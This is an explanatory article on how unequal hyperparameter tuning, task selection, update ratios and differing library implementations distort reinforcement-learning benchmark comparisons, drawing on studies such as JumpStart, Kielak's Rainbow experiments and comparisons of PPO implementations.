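Behaviour cloning often ranks near the bottom of published tables, including those of Tarasov and colleagues. In JumpStart it ranks in the middle on continuous control and second on Atari, behind its filtered version. It is also one of the simplest and least compute-intensive of the ten methods. Omi and colleagues attribute its higher ranking to tuning, which is plausible because few researchers have a reason to run 200 tuning trials on a method they expect to beat.

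But the datasets and the scoring also favour imitation. A trained expert policy generated all the Atari data, so copying it is a good strategy. The MuJoCo data come from single policies at fixed stages of training, so an algorithm doesn't have to separate good behaviour from bad. On JumpStart's scale, a policy that copies the data faithfully scores about 1 whatever the quality of the data, and scores above 1 don't improve the optimality gap.

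On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, plain behaviour cloning has an IQM of 0.222, compared with 0.878 for ACT. It is safe to conclude that an untuned behaviour-cloning score is a poor baseline, but not that imitation is generally as good as the more elaborate methods.

### Configurations vary more than seeds

Researchers with spare computer time can try more configurations or run more seeds of their current one. Omi and colleagues compared how much scores varied across configurations and across seeds for 731 pairings of algorithm and dataset. They found more variation across configurations in 92% of pairings, and in 83% after they removed outliers. Running twenty seeds of a badly chosen configuration gives a precise estimate of its score, but researchers learn little about the algorithm from that score.

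The 92% depends partly on the width of the search. The learning rates in JumpStart usually span a factor of 1,000, which includes values that ruin training. If the researchers had searched only sensible values, performance would have varied less between configurations. Among the top quarter of configurations, it varied about as much as it did between seeds. It therefore makes sense to search first and then use the remaining runs to test the chosen configuration on different seeds. Omi and colleagues call 25 to 50 trials a practical compromise, though by their curves that number is better for finding a strong policy than for ranking ten close competitors.

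The choice of hyperparameters to tune also matters. On Atari, the learning rate had the strongest association with the score for every algorithm. In continuous control, the most influential setting was the discount factor for BCQ, the network width for Decision Transformer and the penalty for straying from the recorded actions for ReBRAC. The top three hyperparameters accounted for 54% to 78% of the total association, but they often changed between environments. A team that tunes only the learning rate for every baseline may miss the setting that matters most for some of them.

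### The choice of tasks can crown a different winner

Even after thorough tuning, the winner depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. To measure this, Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of four sizes from their 57 control tasks, with 2,000 subsets per size. They counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both the IQM and the optimality gap.

| Tasks in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
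|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 tasks, the share was about 10%. Many published evaluations are no larger than these subsets. For example, the continuous-control comparison in the original Decision Transformer paper had 12 tasks (four environments with three datasets each).

These percentages probably understate the problem. A 25-task subset contains nearly half of the full 57-task suite, so its results must agree with the full suite's to some extent. Two independent suites of 25 tasks could produce different winners more often. The count also excludes subsets in which the winner changed under only one of the two measures.

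A researcher who wanted a particular algorithm to win could do much better than picking tasks at random. Among the 8,000 random subsets, the team found a 12-task subset on which ACT clearly wins, a 10-task subset on which Decision Transformer wins and another 12-task subset on which BCQ wins. A team that develops its method on a handful of tasks, drops the ones where nothing works and publishes the rest makes a similar selection without cheating.

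Much of the disagreement comes from the source of the recorded behaviour. ACT led on human demonstrations, IQL on data from reinforcement learning agents, BCQ on data from scripted controllers and Decision Transformer on data from cloned policies. The rankings from five such sources had an average tau of about 0.17. Random groups of tasks with the same sizes had a tau of about 0.26, so small group size alone does not explain the low agreement.

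These differences are partly predictable. Omi and colleagues trained a model to recommend three algorithms based on properties such as the data source and episode length, and tested it on environments excluded from training. For 63% of datasets, the three recommendations included the best algorithm, compared with 47% when always recommending the three strongest algorithms overall.

### Tuning offline agents with online tests

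JumpStart shares a weakness with most research on offline learning. It chooses between configurations by running the trained policies in the simulator. With 200 trials of 100 episodes each, this takes 20,000 test episodes for one algorithm on one dataset. People usually turn to offline learning because trying things out is expensive or dangerous, and a hospital or factory could not run that many episodes to choose a learning rate.

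In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) distinguish situations by how much a team can test policies before deployment. In the strictest, the team trains a single policy and deploys it untested. In another, it trains several policies, tries them in the real environment and deploys the best. They found that many papers do the latter without documenting how many tests they used, so differences in tuning are mixed with differences between algorithms. Omi and colleagues describe their procedure and gave every algorithm the same kind of test, but their ranking shows which algorithm produces the best policies for someone who can test them all.

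The ranking could easily be different for someone who can't tune on every dataset, because an algorithm that does well at almost any setting is then the safer choice. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) therefore calls such tuning overly optimistic for practical offline use. Its experiments use one configuration for each family of tasks and take the main settings from earlier algorithms instead of choosing them by test returns.

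There are also ways to choose between policies from the recorded data alone. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which Omi and colleagues discuss, tested this with 2,560 policies on ten control tasks. It used fitted Q evaluation, which trains a separate network on the dataset to estimate a finished policy's return. This often ranked the policies well. The study is old and covers only three algorithms, so it does not settle whether JumpStart's leaderboard would look the same if the researchers had chosen the configurations this way.

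### Retuning the baselines of a new method

JumpStart compares existing algorithms with each other, while most papers compare baselines with a new method developed by the same people who run the baselines. *Guided Flow Policy* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, December 2025) is one of these papers, and it retuned its strongest competitors before claiming to outperform them.

The two competitors were ReBRAC and FQL. FQL trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, then trains a faster policy to stay close to this model while choosing actions with high Q-values. Guided Flow Policy (GFP) builds on FQL, but its generative model gives more weight to recorded actions with high Q-values. The comparison used OGBench, a collection of offline tasks harder than those in D4RL. The paper that introduced FQL had already published scores for both competitors. The table shows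 those scores and the new ones, each averaged over five tasks on a scale up to 100.

| Tasks | What changed | ReBRAC | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | higher discount factor | 81 → 95.9 | 79 → 88.1 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | higher discount factor | 2 → 12.9 | 4 → 6.5 |
| Ant in a giant maze | larger batches of data per update | 26 → 33.2 | 9 → 16.3 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | ReBRAC's critics combined as in FQL | 22 → 59.2 | 58 (not rerun) |

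In the large humanoid maze, ReBRAC trails FQL in the published scores but leads in the new ones. In the medium maze, ReBRAC's 36-point deficit becomes a tie. The researchers raised the discount factor to 0.995 for the large ant maze and to 0.999 for the large humanoid maze. This probably helped because the reward is many steps away, as in the mazes that Tarasov and colleagues studied.

Retuning ReBRAC also changed how it compared with the new method, GFP. In the large ant maze, GFP scored 93.8, almost 13 points above ReBRAC's published score of 81 but about 2 points below its retuned score of 95.9. In the large humanoid maze, GFP's lead over ReBRAC shrank from about 16 points to 5.

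GFP still came out ahead, averaging 53.2 across 105 OGBench tasks, compared with 46.7 for FQL and 43.9 for ReBRAC. This lead is more convincing than a larger one over the published numbers would have been. The researchers also tuned with four seeds and used eight different ones for the final scores, so those scores aren't inflated by settings that happened to do well on the tuning seeds.

Their comparison is still not perfectly even, because some baseline scores come from the earlier paper. GFP also had an optional formula for its learning target, which the team switched on for the task families where it helped. In one family, where a robot arm moves two cubes, GFP scored 47.2 with this option and about 28 without it, while FQL scored 29. The option is arguably part of the new algorithm, but it also gave the team an extra setting to tune for GFP. The jump from 22 to 59.2 is not purely due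 to hyperparameters either, because combining ReBRAC's critics differently is closer to changing the algorithm than to changing a learning rate.

Retuning barely helped ReBRAC on some tasks. Its score rose from 12 to 12.6 on the two-cube tasks, and from 41 to 41.6 on a set of tasks with drawers, windows and other objects. Nobody could have known before retuning which published scores were far too low.

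### QMIX and the variants that claimed to beat it

Untuned baselines can mislead a line of research, as happened with QMIX, an algorithm for teams of cooperating agents. QMIX gives each agent its own Q-values and trains a network to combine them into a value for the team. The network is constrained so that raising an agent's Q-value never lowers the team's value. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest Q-value, and the joint action will also have the highest team value according to the network.

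Because of its monotonicity constraint, QMIX can't correctly represent the values of actions in games where an action is good only if a teammate does the same. Several later algorithms relaxed the constraint and reported higher scores than QMIX on a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, which suggested that the constraint had limited QMIX's performance.

In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) noticed that the later algorithms also came with different optimisers, network sizes and other details. They first tuned QMIX separately for each battle. Its win rate rose from 0% to 100% in one of the hardest battles, from 0% to 93% in another and from 3% to 93% in a third. Some settings were useful only within a narrow range. In one battle, the agents did better when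 their share of random actions declined over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, but with 1,000,000 steps learning collapsed.

They then ran the same kind of grid search for QMIX and its competitors, using two battles to choose one general configuration per algorithm. On the hardest tasks, QMIX averaged 94.9%. Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX, three variants proposed as improvements on QMIX, averaged 92.7%, 92.5% and 90.5%. Even VDN, an older and simpler method that adds up the agents' values, reached 91.2%.

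This is good evidence that the variants' published advantage did not come from relaxing the constraint, but weaker evidence that QMIX is the best of them. Qatten matched QMIX exactly in seven of the nine StarCraft battles and trailed by two points in another. Nearly all of the difference came from the remaining battle, one of the two used for tuning, where QMIX won 75% and Qatten 62%. Hu and colleagues also shrank some competitors' networks to make the sizes comparable. They cut one of QPLEX's networks to about a third of its original size, which may have put QPLEX at a disadvantage.

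As with JumpStart's before-and-after comparison, more than the hyperparameters changed, since the tuned QMIX also used a different optimiser and a different way of computing its learning targets. The agents are now outdated, but the results for ReBRAC and FQL show that published baselines were still far too weak four years later.

### Why good settings often fail to transfer

A configuration that works well for one task may not work well for another, so researchers can't tune each baseline once and reuse the settings forever. For example, Rainbow's developers tuned it for 200 million frames of Atari play. When other researchers introduced the much shorter Atari 100k benchmark in 2019, they reported that their new algorithm, SimPLe, beat Rainbow on it. A third team then beat SimPLe with Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), which is the same algorithm as Rainbow with hyperparameters adjusted for the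 short benchmark.

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied how common such failures are. They varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and of DrQ(ε), a version of DQN adapted to the short benchmark. They trained both agents on 26 Atari games for 400,000 and 40 million frames, with five seeds per setting, or about 108,000 runs in total.

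To summarise the results, they ranked the values of each hyperparameter in every situation and measured how far each value moved up or down:

inconsistency = average over all values of (worst rank − best rank) / (number of values − 1)

If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another, the first and third each move two places and the second doesn't move, so the inconsistency score is (2/2 + 0/2 + 2/2) / 3 = 0.67. A score of 0 means the order never changes and the old settings are safe to reuse. Values whose results overlap within the noise share a rank, so small random differences count for less.

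Settings transferred fairly well between the two agents, with all scores below 0.5, which is not surprising because both descend from DQN. Settings mostly did not transfer between the short and long training runs, and they transferred worst between games. The comparison with games is a little unfair, because the gap between a value's best and worst rank can only grow as more situations are added. A value has many more chances to do unusually well or badly across 26 games than across two agents.

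The best hyperparameter values differed between games and between short and long runs. For DrQ(ε) in the long runs, a batch size of 4 was the best choice on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest and the worst on nearly all the other games. DER and DrQ(ε) did best in the short runs when they updated their networks after every step, but in the long runs updating after every sixth step was much better. The narrowest network tested was the worst in the short runs and the best in the long ones.

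The update horizon gives some idea of the mechanism. This is the number of real rewards, *n*, that the agent adds up before it falls back on its own estimate:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (highest Q-value after *n* steps)

Early in training, the network's estimates are poor, so it helps to rely on more real rewards. But a sum of ten rewards varies more than a single reward, and it depends on ten actions that an older policy chose. After long training, the estimates are better, so these drawbacks may outweigh the benefit. This fits the results, in which horizons around 10 worked best in the short runs and lower ones worked best in the long runs. On Gopher, DER's return after 40 million frames was about 28 times higher with a horizon of 1 than with its standard horizon of 10.

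Obando-Ceron and colleagues suspect a more general cause. In ordinary supervised learning, the examples and correct answers stay the same throughout training. An agent such as DQN collects its own examples, and its own network helps compute the answers it trains on. Changing the batch size therefore affects how well the agent learns from its data, what data it collects next and what answers it later trains on. How these effects combine depends on the game and the length of training. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured how well settings transfer and did not test the cause directly.

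A baseline that uses settings from another task may be almost untuned. Researchers often choose hyperparameters on three to five games and then report results on the full set, which favours whichever algorithm suits those few games.

Tuned settings can still transfer partly to new environments. Omi and colleagues built better default settings for six offline algorithms by taking the median of each hyperparameter across the top tenth of trials from many environments. They then tested these settings on 25 environments not used to choose them. The IQM was 0.70, about halfway between 0.47 with the library's default settings and 0.93 with full tuning.

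The same analysis showed how weak default settings can be. For each environment, the researchers identified the range of values most common among the best trials. Depending on the algorithm, the library's defaults fell within this range 33% to 63% of the time, compared with 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search range.

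## Unequal numbers of learning updates

A carefully tuned baseline can still be at a disadvantage if it trains less on the experience it collects. DQN and its relatives store past steps in a replay memory and could train on them any number of times, but by default they update the network only once every four steps. In 2018 and 2019, several new agents seemed to need far less experience than DQN or Rainbow to play Atari games. Much of that advantage disappeared when other researchers let the older agents update more often. The same problem can arise whenever two algorithms do different amounts of learning per step.

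### SimPLe, an agent that practises in a learned simulation

The boldest claim was for SimPLe, an agent introduced in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019). SimPLe trains a network to predict the next frame and reward from the last four frames and an action. Agents that use a learned model of the game like this one are called model-based, while DQN, Rainbow and PPO are model-free.

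SimPLe works in 15 rounds. In each round it plays 6,400 real steps, retrains the model, and then uses PPO to train a policy on at least 800,000 steps inside the model. The simulated episodes last only about 50 steps and start from situations from real play, because the model's errors build up over time. In total, SimPLe takes about 100,000 real steps per game. Each step lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play.

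SimPLe learned faster than PPO and a "highly tuned" Rainbow on nearly all of 26 Atari games. Rainbow needed more than twice as many interactions to match SimPLe on over half the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway.

However, Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow only on Pong, and picked the configuration that scored best over one million interactions. That configuration made no updates during the first 20,000 steps, which is 2% of a million-step run but 20% of the 100,000-step run in which Rainbow was compared with SimPLe. They also tried updating after every step, but chose the usual update every four steps.

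### Calculating the update ratio

The update ratio measures how much an agent trains on its experience:

update ratio = network updates / real environment steps

Standard DQN and Rainbow make one learning update for every four environment steps. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, calculated a comparable figure for SimPLe. SimPLe's agent takes 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones, so it experiences 806,400 / 6,400 = 126 steps per real step. A DQN-type agent that learned from all of them at its usual rate would make 126 / 4 = 31.5 updates per real step.

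This figure is hypothetical because SimPLe learns with PPO, which organises its updates differently. It is also slightly low, because some rounds use two or three times as many simulated steps. SimPLe's total of 15.2 million simulated steps gives a ratio of about 37.

Kielak made the same calculation for an earlier agent by Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), which added 100 simulated steps to every real one. The table compares these ratios with those of the modified agents described below. The last column ignores any delay before learning starts.

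| Agent | Update ratio | Updates in 100,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN and Rainbow | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Rainbow, van Hasselt and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 |
| Rainbow, Kielak | 8 | 800,000 |
| Holland, Talvitie and Bowling's agent | 25.25 | 2,525,000 |
| SimPLe, on Kielak's accounting | 31.5 | 3,150,000 |

Simulated steps can't contain more information about the game than the real steps that trained the model. Kielak therefore suspected that SimPLe's advantage came mainly from the extra updates. If so, Rainbow should catch up by replaying its real steps more often. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling had already given DQN extra updates, and Kielak notes that their agent that learned a model during play did no better than this DQN.

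### Rainbow with more updates

Kielak's modified Rainbow made eight updates after every step, the number that gave the best results. At 100,000 interactions, it outscored the tuned Rainbow of Kaiser and colleagues on all 26 games. It outscored SimPLe on 13 games and scored lower on the other 13. On Freeway, it scored 25.0, compared with 16.7 for SimPLe and 0.1 for the tuned Rainbow. It finished training in under a day on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks, though the hardware differed.

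The two agents were good at different games. SimPLe scored almost three times as much as the modified Rainbow on Crazy Climber, while Rainbow scored more than twice as much as SimPLe on Hero. Rainbow had the higher median normalised score (0.20 versus 0.10), but averaging Kielak's per-game figures gives SimPLe the higher mean (0.37 versus 0.29). The fairest conclusion is that the agents performed about equally well overall, but Rainbow used much less computation.

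Kielak's experiment doesn't prove that the update ratio alone made the difference, because the modified Rainbow also reduced its random actions sooner and refreshed the frozen copy of its network more often. Kielak also took the scores for SimPLe and the tuned Rainbow from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the agents.

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) provides better evidence on the ratio itself. It presented Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER) three months before Kielak first submitted a paper. Kielak did not cite it, and the two projects seem to have reached similar conclusions independently. DER made one update per step. Its median score matched SimPLe's after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% higher after 100,000. DER scored higher than SimPLe on 16 of the 26 games according to the published table of scores, or 17 according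 to the paper's text.

DER also had an update horizon of 20 instead of standard Rainbow's three, started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and used a smaller network and a higher learning rate. But van Hasselt and colleagues varied the update frequency on its own too, and found that updating after every step worked much better than updating after every fourth. This made a bigger difference than changing the update horizon.

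They also tried a larger batch size instead of more frequent updates. This agent trained on 128 stored steps after every fourth step, instead of 32 after each one. It processed the same amount of stored experience but scored significantly lower, so the number of updates itself mattered.

In a later version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged that both modified Rainbows were on a par with SimPLe. DER had beaten SimPLe's first published scores but only tied 13–13 with the newer ones. Those came from a version of SimPLe whose model of the game had trained five times longer, with no additional real experience. Both sides had therefore improved their results at 100,000 interactions by using more computation on the same amount of data.

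### Episodic Backward Update and a disputed ratio

Kielak also tested Episodic Backward Update (EBU), a model-free agent from Lee, Choi and Chung's *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018). DQN learns from stored steps in random order, so a reward at the end of an episode can take many updates to affect the values of the early steps. EBU takes a whole episode and works backwards from its end. In a toy problem with four positions and one reward, EBU learned the best path after five updates, while random sampling needed more than 40 to find it with near certainty.

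On 49 Atari games, EBU's mean human-normalised score was 2.54 after 10 million frames, compared with 2.41 for DQN after 200 million. Its median was much lower than DQN's, at 0.52 versus 0.94, so the claim that EBU matches DQN with 5% of the data holds for the mean but not the median.

Kielak picked 25 of these games at random. According to the published scores, EBU beat DQN on 20 of them. When DQN updated after every step instead of every fourth, EBU beat it on only 14. On Atlantis, one of EBU's most impressive results, EBU had scored 87,944 against DQN's 20,667, but the modified DQN scored 232,010.

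It is less clear that EBU had an unfair number of updates. Kielak read the published algorithm as making one update per step. A NeurIPS reviewer had raised the same concern in 2019, and Lee and colleagues replied that EBU updated once every four steps, like DQN. However, *Episodic Backwards Update (EBU) Procedure*, a third-party guide to the released code, lists an update frequency of 1.

The training times support Lee and colleagues. On the same type of graphics processor, the basic version of EBU took 152 hours for all 49 games and DQN took 138. Four times as many updates would probably have increased the training time by much more than 10%. If EBU did update at DQN's normal rate, Kielak's DQN updated four times as often as EBU and still scored lower on most games.

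But the EBU scores in this comparison came from an adaptive version that trains 11 networks in parallel and regularly replaces them all with copies of the best one. Even at one update per network every four steps, that makes 11 / 4 = 2.75 updates per step in total, so the two agents had equal data but unequal numbers of updates. Their computation also differed, and Lee and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that the adaptive version might need 11 times as much for the same data.

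### Which resource to hold equal

Researchers can equalise the number of interactions, the number of updates, the amount of computation or the training time across algorithms, but usually not all four at once. Each choice favours different algorithms.

Equal interactions favour agents that do a lot of work per step, such as SimPLe. This is reasonable if real experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect. If an agent acts and learns in turn, its training time is roughly

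training time = real steps × (time per step + update ratio × time per update)

An Atari emulator takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step, according to Kaiser and colleagues. Suppose an update takes 5 milliseconds and a robot needs 100 milliseconds per step.

| Update ratio | Atari, per step | Robot, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.65 ms | 101.25 ms |
| 8 | 40.4 ms | 140 ms |

Raising the ratio from 1/4 to 8 makes training about 24 times slower on Atari but only 1.4 times slower on the robot. The slowdown on the robot should be acceptable if it saves many real steps, but on Atari the agent could simply collect more experience instead. SimPLe's model needed 32 milliseconds to produce a frame, about 80 times as long as a step of the real emulator. With 500,000 interactions, even the tuned Rainbow of Kaiser and colleagues beat SimPLe's 100,000-interaction scores on 24 of the 26 games. A limit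 of 100,000 interactions therefore makes sense on Atari only as a stand-in for tasks where experience is hard to collect.

Comparing algorithms after equal numbers of updates helps show whether one learning rule improves performance more per update than another. But updates differ in size. A Rainbow update uses 32 stored steps, while an EBU update can use a whole episode, and Kielak's ratio excludes the updates that train SimPLe's model of the game. Matching the number of updates therefore favours algorithms with large updates that take more computation.

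Comparing algorithms at equal computation favours simple ones, especially when the environment takes little computation to run, while comparing them at equal training time favours those that can spread their work over several processors. For example, Adaptive EBU trained 11 networks but took only 47% longer than DQN, because Lee and colleagues trained the networks in parallel on several graphics processors.

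Practical constraints can also limit the number of updates. Thomas, Benechehab and colleagues (2024), in *Fair model-based reinforcement learning comparisons with explicit and consistent update frequency*, point out that real systems often allow updates only between deployments. An algorithm that needs an update after every step may be unusable on such systems, however well it does on a benchmark. They recommend stating the update frequency and keeping it consistent across algorithms.

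Using the same update frequency for every algorithm is the right choice when the application dictates how often an agent can learn. If only interactions are scarce, it makes more sense to tune the update ratio separately for each algorithm, with the same tuning budget, and to report how much computation each one used. A shared ratio may suit one algorithm much better than another, just as a shared learning rate can.

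### When extra updates harm learning

More updates don't always help. Kielak's modified DQN scored lower than standard DQN on 9 of the 25 games. On Krull, the score fell from 24,109 to 8,775, and on Up'n Down from 9,468 to 3,196. Other differences could also have affected the results, because the standard scores match those in the EBU paper, while the modified agent ran on a different code library, Dopamine, and had a different exploration schedule.

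The hyperparameter study by Obando-Ceron and colleagues provides better evidence: the same agents did best with frequent updates in short runs but not in long ones. This difference may also explain why Kaiser and colleagues rejected frequent updates for Rainbow, since their search used runs of one million interactions, ten times as long as those in the comparison with SimPLe.

One plausible cause is overfitting. Early in training, the replay memory contains few steps, most of them from a poor policy. A network that trains on them repeatedly may fit them too closely and then struggle to learn from better experience. Errors in the agent's targets can also grow over many updates before fresh experience corrects them.

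Updates on simulated steps can also make learning unstable. For linear value estimates, van Hasselt and colleagues proved that learning from uniformly sampled, complete episodes in a replay memory is stable. If a learned model instead predicts the next step from those stored situations, the value estimates can grow without limit. The model may predict situations that never occur in the memory, and the agent then uses its value estimates for them as targets without ever correcting those estimates directly. The proof shows only that this can happen, and SimPLe was stable enough to learn many games.

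### Learned models after SimPLe

The ties with Rainbow cast doubt on how SimPLe uses a learned model, but a model can be used in other ways. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggested using one to look ahead from the agent's current situation and choose an action. A replay memory can't be used this way because it rarely contains that exact situation. In a small maze of four rooms, their agent learned faster the further it looked ahead.

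*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) presented EfficientZero, an agent that looks ahead with a learned model and exceeded the median human score with 100,000 interactions per game. SimPLe and the modified Rainbows are no longer competitive, with medians of roughly 10% to 20% of human performance. The same paper recounts another case in which a simpler method caught up. One team improved agents with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image, and two later teams did better by training on altered images without the contrastive part.

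In robot control, *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (2022) reports that planning with a learned model can significantly improve performance and data efficiency, but that well-tuned model-free agents are strong baselines.

More recently, *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) studied agents that, like SimPLe, train on steps generated by a model. These agents did well on the robot tasks in OpenAI Gym, but their performance could drop sharply in the DeepMind Control Suite, even though the two collections have similar physics and types of task. According to a plain-language summary of the paper, the simulated experience itself sometimes made performance worse. Comparing such agents with a baseline that has a well-tuned update ratio would show whether a learned model adds anything on one set of tasks, but researchers would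 still have to repeat the comparison on others.

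## Different code and environment settings under the same name

The dispute over EBU's update ratio arose because readers could not be sure from the published algorithm how the program behaved. Most papers leave similar gaps because they describe an algorithm in about a page of equations and pseudocode. Whoever writes the program has to decide the rest, such as how to scale the observations or how to treat an episode that runs out of time. As a result, two programs that are both called "PPO" or both called "DQN" can score very differently with the same hyperparameters.

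Researchers often assume that different implementations of the same algorithm are interchangeable. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) identified 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that either replaced an algorithm's original implementation with another or switched between two implementations within one study.

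### Five programs called PPO

To test the assumption, Hundal and colleagues compared the original PPO implementation from OpenAI Baselines with those in four popular libraries: Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They gave all five the same hyperparameters and trained each on 56 Atari games, with five runs per game. Each run's score was the average over its last 100 training episodes, normalised so that a professional human tester scored 1.

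About half of the PPO runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the human score, but fewer than 15% did with RLlib and Tianshou. A new algorithm that beat the human score in 30% of its runs would look much better than PPO if compared with RLlib's version, and clearly worse if compared with CleanRL's.

Some of the low scores may come from misleading examples rather than faults in the learning code. Tianshou's developers traced their library's low scores to one such example in its repository. The researchers had followed each library's examples closely, so other careful users could easily have got the same poor baseline. The cause of RLlib's low scores remains unknown.

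The three stronger programs looked equivalent across all 56 games because none reliably beat another, but their scores differed significantly on nine individual games. The table gives the average scores for six of these nine. The last column is for Baselines with a shorter limit on episode length.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
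| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

The differences on Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis came from the environment. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL limited episodes to 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, while Baselines used an older environment library with a higher limit. Once the researchers gave Baselines the same limit, the three programs no longer differed significantly on these games. The longer episodes had more than doubled the Baselines score on Atlantis but lowered it on the other two, so no simple correction could have made the original scores comparable.

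Results on six games still differed between the programs. The researchers switched off two other features that varied between the programs, a cap on the size of each network update and the averaging of updates over several processes, but the differences remained. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL then pointed out two more possible causes, the handling of time limits and the clipping of value estimates.

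Some of the nine differences may be due to chance. Testing 56 games at the usual 5% threshold should give about three false positives even if the programs are identical. Dividing the threshold by 56, a strict but common correction, leaves four significant differences before the change to the episode limit and only one after it, on Chopper Command. With five runs per program, the corrected test can easily miss real differences, and the gap on Gopher looks too large to dismiss. The evidence for the large gap between the top three programs and the other two is much stronger.

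A smaller experiment on DQN gave similar results. Hundal and colleagues ran five implementations with the same hyperparameters on three games, and most did worse than the one in Dopamine, a Google library whose version DQN's inventors had endorsed. Stable Baselines3 starts reducing the share of random actions immediately, while Dopamine keeps it high for a while first. At the start of an episode, before the agent has four frames to look at, one program fills in the missing frames with copies of a frame and the other with zeros. The researchers did not test these differences separately, but the schedule for random actions is a likely cause of the gap in scores, since OpenAI's developers had already found that it strongly affected DQN's performance.

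### Details that the papers leave out

The problem was known well before 2025. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) listed nine features of OpenAI's PPO program that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all, and that the TRPO baseline lacked. For example, the program rescales observations to mean zero and variance one, divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, and on some tasks gradually lowers the learning rate.

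None of these extras depends on PPO's central idea, so the researchers could remove them from PPO and, with slight changes, add them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average return in this table.

| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

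The usual comparison, between the first two rows, puts PPO ahead by 501, 470 and 220 points. When both algorithms have the extras, PPO's lead falls to 242 on the walker and a statistically negligible 47 on the hopper, and it trails by 224 on the humanoid. Most of the improvement people credited to PPO's clipped objective therefore came from features that any similar algorithm could use.

The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for a good combination of extras for TRPO but gave PPO OpenAI's standard set. This difference may explain part of TRPO's lead on the humanoid. The table is stronger evidence that the extras help both algorithms than that TRPO outperforms PPO.

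The researchers also removed the clipped objective and tuned the extras. This version scored close to standard PPO on the hopper, slightly higher on the humanoid, and 13% lower on the walker. It outscored the version with the clipped objective but no extras on all three tasks.

A larger study from the same year suggests that no set of extras is always best. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built more than 50 such choices into one program as options and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. Their most surprising result came from the policy network's initial random weights. Smaller weights in the last layer make the robot's first actions almost independent of what it observes, and this change alone raised performance on the humanoid by 66%. Papers rarely mention this setting, so a gain from it could easily be mistaken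 for an improvement in the algorithm.

Rescaling the value estimates was crucial on the half-cheetah and the humanoid but significantly hurt performance on the walker. OpenAI's program also limited how far a value estimate could move in one round of training, a feature absent from the PPO paper. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this made agents worse at every limit they tried. A faithful copy of OpenAI's program can therefore be a weaker baseline than a modified one.

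These two studies are dated and cover only PPO and its relatives, but current libraries still differ in similar ways. Janssens (2025) went through the code for PPO, TD3 and SAC in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL line by line for a master's thesis, *How Stable are Baselines*. By default, SAC starts learning after 100 steps in Stable Baselines3, 5,000 in CleanRL and 25,000 in TorchRL. If PPO's policy proposes a torque outside the allowed range, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL cut it off at the limit, while TorchRL squeezes all torques smoothly into the range. TD3's networks have layers of 400 and 300 units in Stable Baselines3 and two layers of 256 units in the other two libraries. Users can change some of these settings only by editing the code.

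### How a change of program alters a conclusion

A difference in scores matters most if it changes a decision, such as which algorithm to call better or which settings to recommend. Janssens compared the rankings of PPO, TD3 and SAC on eight MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each. The ranking mostly stayed the same across the three libraries when they used the same settings, but arguably changed in half of the comparisons when each library used its own defaults. Researchers who run different libraries with default settings may therefore disagree about which baseline is strongest.

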